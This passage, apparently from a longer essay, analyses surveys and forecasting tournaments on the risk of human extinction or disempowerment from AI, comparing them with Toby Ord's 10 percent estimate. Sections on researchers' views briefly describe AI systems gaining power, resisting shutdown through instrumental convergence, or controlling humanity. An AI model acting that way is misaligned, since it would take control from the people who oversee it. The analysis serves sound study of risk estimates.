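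The first three surveys all included a question about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would exist at some point and divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

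From 2022 AI Impacts also asked more directly for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It wrote several versions of this question and gave each respondent one of them at random:

- The general question gives the cause as "future AI advances".
- The control question gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
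- The hundred-year question, new in 2023, is the general question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

| Survey | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | – | – |
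| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| 2024 | General | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three direct versions | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

Grace and colleagues describe the 2023 shares for the direct questions in one passage as the share of people who gave more than 10 percent, and elsewhere as the share who gave at least 10 percent. Only the second description fits the control question, because if 51 percent of respondents had answered above 10 percent, the median would have been above 10 percent.

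### Median, mean and share

People who quote these surveys often confuse the median answer, the mean answer, and the share of respondents who answered 10 percent or more. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers.

Suppose five researchers put the risk at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 15.6 percent, mostly because of the one person who said 60. Two of the five, or 40 percent, gave at least 10 percent. From these answers, a journalist could truthfully report that the typical researcher says 5 percent, that researchers say about 16 percent on average, or that four in ten say at least 10 percent.

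The real answers to the general question in 2023 had a similar distribution. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70 percent. An answer of 70 percent adds as much to the mean as fourteen answers of 5 percent, but affects the median no more than an answer of 11 percent.

The median has its own weakness. Because people like round numbers, a few changed answers can move it a long way. If the researcher who said 5 percent in the invented example says 10 instead, the median doubles to 10 percent while the mean rises only from 15.6 to 16.6. Something similar probably happened between 2023 and 2024, when the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 percent but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Across the three direct questions together, the share of answers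 at 10 percent or more rose from between 46 and 47 percent to 51 percent, and that small increase was enough to raise the median.

When the median is exactly 10 percent, at least half of respondents gave 10 percent or more, and at least half gave 10 percent or less. So the control question supports the headline "half of researchers say at least 10 percent" no better than it supports "half of researchers say at most 10 percent".

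### How the questions compare with Ord's

The outcome in the direct questions is close to Ord's existential catastrophe. It covers extinction and the outcome Ord described, in which people survive but permanently lose their power. It probably leaves out some futures that he counts, such as an inescapable dystopia run by humans.

The causes and time limits fit less well, because no version of the question has both Ord's cause and his deadline. The control question comes closest to his cause, unaligned AI, but has no deadline, so a catastrophe in the year 2500 would count. The hundred-year question has almost exactly his deadline but covers any way in which AI might cause the catastrophe, including misuse by people. The median answer is 10 percent on the control question, the same as Ord's figure, and 5 percent on the hundred-year question.

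Respondents answer the question about extremely bad outcomes on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist, so their answers should be compared with Ord's one in five. The 2023 respondents were much less worried than Ord, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent.

The surveys also bear on Ord's one-in-two chance that such machines arrive within a hundred years. He used the 2016 result, which gave an even chance that they would be possible by 2061. AI Impacts also asked a similar-sounding question, when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 2016 respondents gave an even chance only by 2136. That date falls after Ord's hundred years, so an estimate based on it would have put the chance of arrival below one half. In the 2024 survey the two dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio, and both fall within his hundred years. If Ord took his one-in-two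 figure from the latest survey in the same way, he would have reason to raise it, and with the one-in-five chance unchanged, his total would rise above 10 percent.

None of the surveys shows that Ord influenced researchers. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent in 2016, four years before his book, and still 5 percent in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues do not mention him in the main text of their paper. The 2024 median for the general question equals his estimate, but it followed two years of rapid progress in AI and public warnings from prominent researchers, either of which is a likelier cause than his book.

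The respondents also may not share Ord's reasons. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, taking actions to gain power. Ord's argument depends on that trait, so some respondents who gave a figure near his may have been thinking of another kind of catastrophe.

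### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

The slogan came from people outside machine learning research. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, said in a talk called *The AI Dilemma* that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10 percent chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. That month they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar claim in *The New York Times*, citing a 2022 survey of more than 700 academics and researchers.

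Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in April 2023 and traced it to the control question. The survey had 738 participants, but only 162 answered that question. Their median answer was 10 percent, so the "half of AI researchers" in the claim were about 81 people.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that AI Impacts shows most questions to only some respondents so that it can ask more questions and compare wordings. It picks those respondents at random, so they are still a fair sample of everyone who took the survey. She added that in 2023, 95 percent of respondents answered one of the three direct questions and 97 percent answered the question about extremely bad outcomes.

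Her percentages do not apply to the 2022 survey behind the claim, in which only 311 people, about 42 percent of participants, answered either the general or the control question. But her statistical point is correct. With a random sample of 162 answers, the measured share would probably be within about 8 percentage points of the true one, which is accurate enough for a claim about roughly half of a group. In the same survey, 48 percent of 559 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, so the result did not rest on 81 people alone.

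The slogan has worse faults than its small sample. It uses the higher of the medians from two direct questions, 10 percent rather than 5. Its shortest form mentions only extinction, although the question also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts lists this ambiguity among the survey's real limits, since nobody knows how much of their probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some wrote in other dangers. The slogan also attributes the respondents' answers to AI researchers as a whole.

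Later surveys have made a more careful version of the claim easier to defend. AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 results that a third to a half of participants gave 10 percent or more, which fits the range of 38 to 51 percent across the four questions. In December 2024, about half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

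### The people who did not answer

Most of the people AI Impacts contacts never reply. If they think differently from those who do, the results suffer from non-response bias, which a larger sample does not fix. In 2023, about 15 percent of those contacted took part, and 47 percent of the people who saw the general question gave at least 10 percent. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 7 percent, if all the people who didn't reply would have given less than 10 percent, to about 92 percent, if they would all have given at least that much. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an argument about who replies.

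A moderate response bias would still matter. Suppose 31 of every 100 researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 20 percent of them reply to a survey, compared with 10 percent of the others. On average, 6.2 of the worried group and 6.9 of the rest would reply. The worried group would then make up 47 percent of respondents, the share AI Impacts found, despite being only 31 percent of researchers.

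Self-selected respondents can give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before the event, using a question adapted from the general one put to researchers. The audience's mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. Self-selection does not account for the whole gap, because the audience came from a different population, answered more than two years later and saw a slightly different question. But surveying only people keen to discuss the subject would give a very misleading picture.

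AI Impacts tries to avoid this by writing to each author individually. The invitation describes the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. The group also sends reminders and pays respondents, typically $50. Grace considers a response rate of 15 percent normal for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. A normal response rate is evidence against the charge that the survey was unusually careless, but the results can still be heavily biased.

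Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3 percent said it had been a particular interest, which suggests that AI safety researchers made up at most about a tenth of the sample. Those who had thought about it a little or very little gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. So even if worried researchers were more likely to take part, that does not explain the 5 percent median.

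That comparison cannot show whether sceptics stayed away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared an AI catastrophe. Grace knows of a few such refusals. A tiny informal poll suggested that opinions like this might explain about 10 percent of non-responses, though she thinks that figure is too high. Even if it is right, the 2023 share of 47 percent would fall only to about 43 percent, assuming that all of those refusers would have answered below 10 percent and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. But the poll's estimate is very uncertain. In the 2024 survey, only 12 people used a link to explain why they had declined, and two of them mentioned objections to how others would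 use the results.

People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, however, replied at 84 percent of the usual rate and gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, so a sample that represented them proportionally would show slightly more concern. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of the researchers contacted, so their lower response rate can have changed the overall results only a little.

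Critics also suspected that unworried researchers had quit the survey when they reached the questions about extinction. This can hardly have mattered in 2023, because 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace considered a worst case in which the 5 percent who left were the least worried people in the sample, and the least worried 5 percent of those who remained skipped the last question about extinction. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5 percent.

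The same worst case is less reassuring for the 2022 survey, which produced the slogan. Only 73 percent finished that survey, according to Grace and colleagues. If the 27 percent who left had all been less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would lie at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers. There is no evidence that the departures were so one-sided, but the drop-out figures don't rule it out.

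Her defence works better for 5 percent than for 10. The median is at least 5 percent in every published survey, and this still holds in her worst case for 2023. The claim that half of researchers say at least 10 percent depends on a margin of a point or two. On the control question in 2023, about 337 of 661 people said at least 10 percent, and half would have been 331, so a slight bias in either direction would be enough to make the claim true or false.

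Surveys by other people do not settle the matter. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors the question about extremely bad outcomes. Of the 2,652 they contacted, 524 took part, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That question was about whether such a catastrophe is plausible, not how likely it is, and the catastrophe need not be permanent.

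### What a change of wording does

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complains that a survey question asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea and so creates part of the worry. The article connects the surveys with effective altruism, whose members increasingly treat AI as a threat to humanity on the scale of nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts tested its questions by having people think aloud while they answered. It also asks about the same topic in several ways to see whether the results change. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a list of more ordinary dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions identical from 2016 to 2023, so biased wording should affect every year similarly and leave the trend intact, though it could still make every year's figure too high.

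The question about losing control of AI should get answers no higher than the general question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, because loss of control is only one way that could happen. Yet its median answer was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023. The shares of respondents who answered 10 percent or more were closer, at 51 and 47 percent in 2023, and two random groups of that size would differ by at least that much about one time in ten by chance. The conjunction fallacy would also produce higher answers to the narrower question.

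The gap between the direct questions and the one about extremely bad outcomes is larger. In 2023 respondents gave a mean of 9 percent to an extremely bad outcome and 16.2 percent to extinction or disempowerment on the general direct question. The first figure should if anything be higher, because it assumes that high-level machine intelligence exists and covers every extremely bad outcome. The question format probably explains much of the gap. For the first figure, respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, so they could make catastrophe likelier only by taking probability away from the others. The direct questions had a single blank, where they could write any number.

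Respondents may also write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. The main reason to suspect this is the experiment in which examples of rare events cut the public's estimates to almost nothing. AI Impacts gives several answers:

- A person who means 0.0001 percent and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if these were also attempts to write tiny numbers.
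- Grace knows of only one experiment that found such a large effect, and the low answers it produced may be no more reliable than the high ones.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the others, whereas experience with rare risks should have brought their answers down.

These are good reasons to doubt that 5 percent usually stands for one in a million, but they are weaker evidence against smaller errors. A researcher who considers the danger "unlikely but not negligible" could write 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent without seeing a contradiction, much as Fodor turned "unlikely" into 10 percent. Both figures in the dispute over whether researchers say 5 or 10 percent fall within that range.

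### Guesses by people who are not forecasters

Some critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, would object to the surveys even if the sample and wording were perfect, because they think AI researchers have no sound method for predicting an unprecedented event. Grace and colleagues accept much of this premise. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and they take the wide disagreement among answers and the effects of wording on them as signs that the forecasts are inaccurate. They add that averaging many poor guesses sometimes gives a fairly good estimate, but averaging would not remove the shared biases that worry Narayanan and Kapoor.

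In her 2025 reply, Grace gave two reasons to survey researchers anyway. She argued that a survey can disprove the common claim that nobody who works on AI worries about existential risk, even if none of its forecasts is accurate. Etzioni had made that claim in the remark that Ord quoted. She also argued that any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

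The first reason is stronger, and it requires only that many researchers decline to call the risk negligible. Whether the median is 5 or 10 percent makes almost no difference to it. Grace recommends treating the figures as rough estimates and responding with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers, so her position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the slogan suggests.

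### Whether the answers are beliefs

Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI, observed that AI researchers do not behave like people who sincerely believe such odds. If they thought their own industry had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone or permanently disempowering humanity, one would expect many to resign, protest or at least talk about little else, but most machine learning researchers went on writing ordinary papers.

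One answer is that a number on a survey form may not be a considered belief. A respondent who has hardly thought about the subject might type 5 because zero seems rash. The surveys contain a good deal of evidence for this reading. Only a small number of respondents had a particular interest in the subject, and 55 percent of those asked in 2023 thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. More than half called Stuart Russell's worry, that advanced AI will do what people ask for and not what they want, a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

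Respondents also disagree on slowing down. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34 percent would be most optimistic about humanity's future with faster AI progress over the next five years, 34 percent with slower progress and 29 percent with the current speed. While 83 percent were seriously concerned about false information and 77 percent about the manipulation of public opinion, only 46 percent were seriously concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. When another research team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, 3 percent named existential risk.

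Other answers suggest that the estimates reflect what respondents believe. In 2024, 72 percent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from 49 percent in 2016. Most respondents also answered questions about catastrophe in two different forms, and the medians were similar, which would be unlikely if people had typed figures at random. But consistent answers are only weak evidence of belief. Kauk put the general question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10.0 percent, with the middle 90 percent between 3.5 and 15.8. He warns that their outputs are not beliefs and probably reflect published polls. People can also repeat a figure they have heard, and after 2023 many researchers had heard the ten percent figure.

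What researchers do is also an imperfect test of what they believe. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent may think that resigning would not change it, because someone else would take the job. Others expect great benefits along with the danger. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. They may be wrong to accept that risk on everyone's behalf, but continuing to work does not prove that they were insincere.

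Ord had spent years on the question before estimating one in ten, and he could give reasons for both of the numbers he multiplied to get it. Many survey respondents had barely considered the question and had only a few minutes to answer. Their answers are good evidence that the field does not dismiss the danger, but they are not equivalent to hundreds of separate estimates like his.

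## Whether study and debate change researchers' estimates

A handful of studies since 2022 bear on whether weeks of reading and argument change researchers' estimates. In the largest, debate did not bring people nearer to one in ten. AI experts had a median estimate of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters had 0.38 percent, and few people changed their minds during four months of discussion.

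### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the tournament from June to October 2022. They recruited superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead to good shared estimates once the two groups talked to each other.

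In all, 169 people took part. Rose Hadshar, who wrote an account of the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These numbers are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists.

Participants in the tournament refined their forecasts over four stages by discussing them with a team. Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and FRI offered prizes for good written reasoning. For events after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, so participants scored best by predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.

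FRI asked separately about extinction, which it defined as a human population below 5,000, and about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
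| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

People within each group also disagreed widely, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as a sign of guessing. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. An estimate of 10 percent falls within that range but would have been unusual among the superforecasters, three-quarters of whom gave 1 percent or less.

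Even so, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. The experts did the same.

### Comparing the results with Ord's figure

Hadshar compares Ord's 10 percent with the tournament's figures for extinction, but warns that Ord's definition is broader and his period runs to 2120. The definition probably matters much more than the extra twenty years. Many of the teams' arguments for a low estimate were about how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought that a hostile AI system would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

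These are good reasons to doubt that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but they do little to weaken Ord's estimate, because he also counts a future in which people survive but have no say in it. One team argued for a lower forecast on the grounds that AI systems would be more likely "to control and not destroy", since humans could be a useful resource. That outcome closely resembles the one Ord fears.

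The experts' median of 12 percent is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is a different outcome from the one Ord estimated, though the

 number is closer to his. Humanity could recover from such a loss, and it could also lose control of its future without that many deaths.

Hadshar also compares how Ord and the superforecasters rank the risks.

| Source of risk | Ord, existential catastrophe in the next hundred years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
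|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| All sources | 16.7% | 1% |

Hadshar concludes that Ord agrees with the superforecasters on the ratios, with AI about ten times as dangerous as nuclear weapons and nuclear weapons about ten times as dangerous as natural causes. The numbers support only the comparison between nuclear weapons and natural causes. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about five times. (Hadshar also lists Fodor's estimate as 0.0005 percent, a hundred times too low, because his probability of 0.0005 is 0.05 percent.)

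Ord and the superforecasters differ little on nuclear war and natural causes, but very widely on AI and engineered pathogens. So they disagree mostly about new technologies, where past cases help least. Ord's broader definition of existential catastrophe could explain all of the disagreement only if AI and engineered pathogens were far more likely than nuclear war to ruin humanity's future without killing nearly everyone, which is plausible for AI but harder to believe for a pathogen.

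After the tournament, FRI asked some participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. These are the study's closest counterparts to Ord's one in five, which also assumes that advanced AI arrives. Even the experts were much less pessimistic than Ord about what follows AGI, although they were again estimating the risk of extinction alone.

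### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people, even among the most active participants, changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

As Ord conceded, people with different starting estimates may keep disagreeing. Suppose an expert at 3 percent and a superforecaster at 0.38 percent both accept evidence that favours extinction by three to one. By Bayes' rule, the expert moves to about 8.5 percent and the superforecaster to about 1.1 percent. Their odds still differ by a factor of eight. It is harder to explain why people hardly changed their estimates, unless they had already considered most of what they heard or found it unconvincing.

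In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits their explanation, but the long-run forecasts could also reflect a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than it was in 2022.

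In the comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One, who had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by then. They also felt no connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said they had never changed their mind through written comments left at different times, and wished the teams had held calls. The tournament is therefore better evidence about slow written discussion among busy people than about debate in general.

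The participants were also unusual. The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruists in a post titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which had a form for volunteers to fill in about their views on existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who joined were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, a typical AI expert might have given an estimate below 3 percent. The tournament can't show whether this is true, because the organisers didn't assign a random group of machine learning researchers to take part.

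### A closer look at the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the study, in which people on opposite sides of the dispute worked together to find out why they disagreed. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

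Participants again changed their beliefs little after debating each other at length. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Results from the first tournament had suggested this too, since participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. If people disagree about how fragile civilisation is, an argument about reward functions will not resolve that disagreement.

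Some of the disagreement may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, who led the tournament report, and notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent and spreads the risk evenly over ten centuries would give about 1 percent for the next hundred years, a tenth of Ord's estimate for the same period.

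Near-term events may not bring the sides together either. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes would give both groups little reason to revise their views about 2100.

### What the first results showed

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its clearest finding about AI, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is that both groups had expected slower progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and superforecasters 9.7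 percent.

This is evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress, but only indirect evidence about the risk. Superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 still gave a median of 1 percent for extinction by 2100, so a typical one could accept much faster progress and give a risk far below Ord's. To reach his figure, they would also have to change their minds about what AI would do and whether people could stop it.

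Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the graded questions, including those about climate technology, which both groups expected to advance faster than it did. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. FRI also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, are weak evidence for lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, and the corresponding group of experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent. Superforecasters also outscored the experts by predicting one another, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and often discuss forecasts together. A commenter on FRI's announcement observed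 that some other forecasters with excellent records gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. The result will again test their expectations about progress, but it will provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe after AGI arrives.

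### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) examined another possible explanation for the disagreement, which is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments. Field emailed a survey to experts, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10 percent responded, giving 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics. About ten worked on AI safety, mostly people from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field also took part.

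Field asked how well respondents knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AI develops drives towards self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

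The clusters describe which answers tend to go together, and many individuals do not fit either one well. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Those people may think the danger is real but smaller than the people most vocal about it claim.

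Only 21 percent of Field's respondents knew the AI safety term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it at all. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Ord relies on this idea when he argues that an AI system would resist shutdown and gather resources.

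Respondents could know the idea without knowing its name. Just over half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, far more than knew the term well. Testing whether researchers know the term therefore overstates how many have never encountered the arguments.

The next table shows the correlations between familiarity with three safety terms and agreement with three of the statements. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. "Scalable oversight" means methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people.

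| Familiarity with | "Risks are overstated" | "We can always turn off our AIs" | "Researchers should be concerned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

People who knew the more specialised terms were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but the correlation is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Familiarity with any of the three terms was almost unrelated to whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

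The safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of the roughly 80 people who rated the statements were safety researchers. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics. If these seven were also one and a half standard deviations more familiar than average with instrumental convergence, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the safety researchers and among everyone else.

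Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits this, but it would also appear if worry came before learning. Students who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to read about alignment, join a safety fellowship and learn the vocabulary than students who find the first few arguments weak.

Something else could also make researchers both more familiar with the arguments and more worried. A researcher whose friends work on alignment may pick up their vocabulary and their worries, and a taste for abstract argument might have the same effect. To separate these explanations, someone would have to follow the same researchers over time, or choose at random who studies the arguments and see whether their estimates change.

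### Giving researchers something to read

Field included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements before and after:

- An excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that concentrates on other technologies.
- Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future.
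- A *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the comparison.

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the result as a sign that people's worldviews resist change, but the evidence for that is weak. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a fairly large effect. The experiment also measured respondents' agreement with statements, not their probability estimates, so it cannot show whether anyone moved nearer to one in ten.

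Respondents' written objections suggest why a short text might fail. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that anyone who could predict the future from trends would be rich from the stock market. Masrani had made much the same complaint about extrapolating trends in AI. Another respondent saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Readers with these objections want better evidence, which a more emotional account of the danger would not supply.

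The survey's nine statements came from earlier interviews that Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in March 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field gathered transcripts of 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the most common ones into statements. The interviews are useful for seeing how researchers respond to the arguments, whatever they have read before. But Field reports no estimates from before and after the interviews, so we can't tell from them whether hearing the arguments changed anyone's estimate.

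Gates and Collin Burns also studied which written arguments machine learning researchers find compelling. According to Field's summary, the researchers preferred material aimed at their own field, which is usually written by other machine learning researchers and tends to be more technical and less philosophical. Ord, by contrast, is a philosopher who wrote his book for general readers. But a researcher might enjoy a technical paper without changing their estimate, or dislike a philosophical argument and still be unable to answer it.

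Field connects this preference with a distinction drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take the engineering approach start from problems in existing systems and ask which will get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach consider what very advanced systems would be like and allow thought experiments that would be implausible for current ones. Ord's argument for the one-in-five chance is mostly philosophical in this sense. Someone who takes the engineering approach might reject it for lack of evidence from real systems without having any particular probability in mind.

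None of these studies tested the effect of Ord's estimate itself, since none compared people who had seen it with people who had not. Some of the tournament's experts had probably seen it, given how many had been to effective altruism meetups.

Such a comparison would also need to account for anchoring, because seeing a number can pull people's estimates towards it whether or not they find the reasons convincing. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird warned soon after the book appeared that readers could anchor too strongly on Ord's figures. One way to separate the effect of the number from that of the arguments would be to give three groups of researchers the same arguments, with no number, with 10 percent or with 1 percent, and to give other groups only a number. If estimates moved towards whichever number people saw, the number would be causing the change, whereas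 a similar shift in all the groups that read the arguments would be due to Ord's reasoning.

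## Ten percent in researchers' public statements since 2023

Since 2023, several of the best-known people in AI have given their own probabilities of catastrophe, often close to one in ten, in interviews and on social media. They were talking about human extinction or AI risk in general, and did not present their figures as answers to Ord.

In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and many other prominent people in AI signed the Statement on AI Risk, the best-known joint warning of that year. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, but it didn't estimate that risk. Someone could sign it believing the risk was 1 percent or 50 percent, so a signature is not evidence of agreement with Ord's estimate.

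### Hinton's 10 to 20 percent

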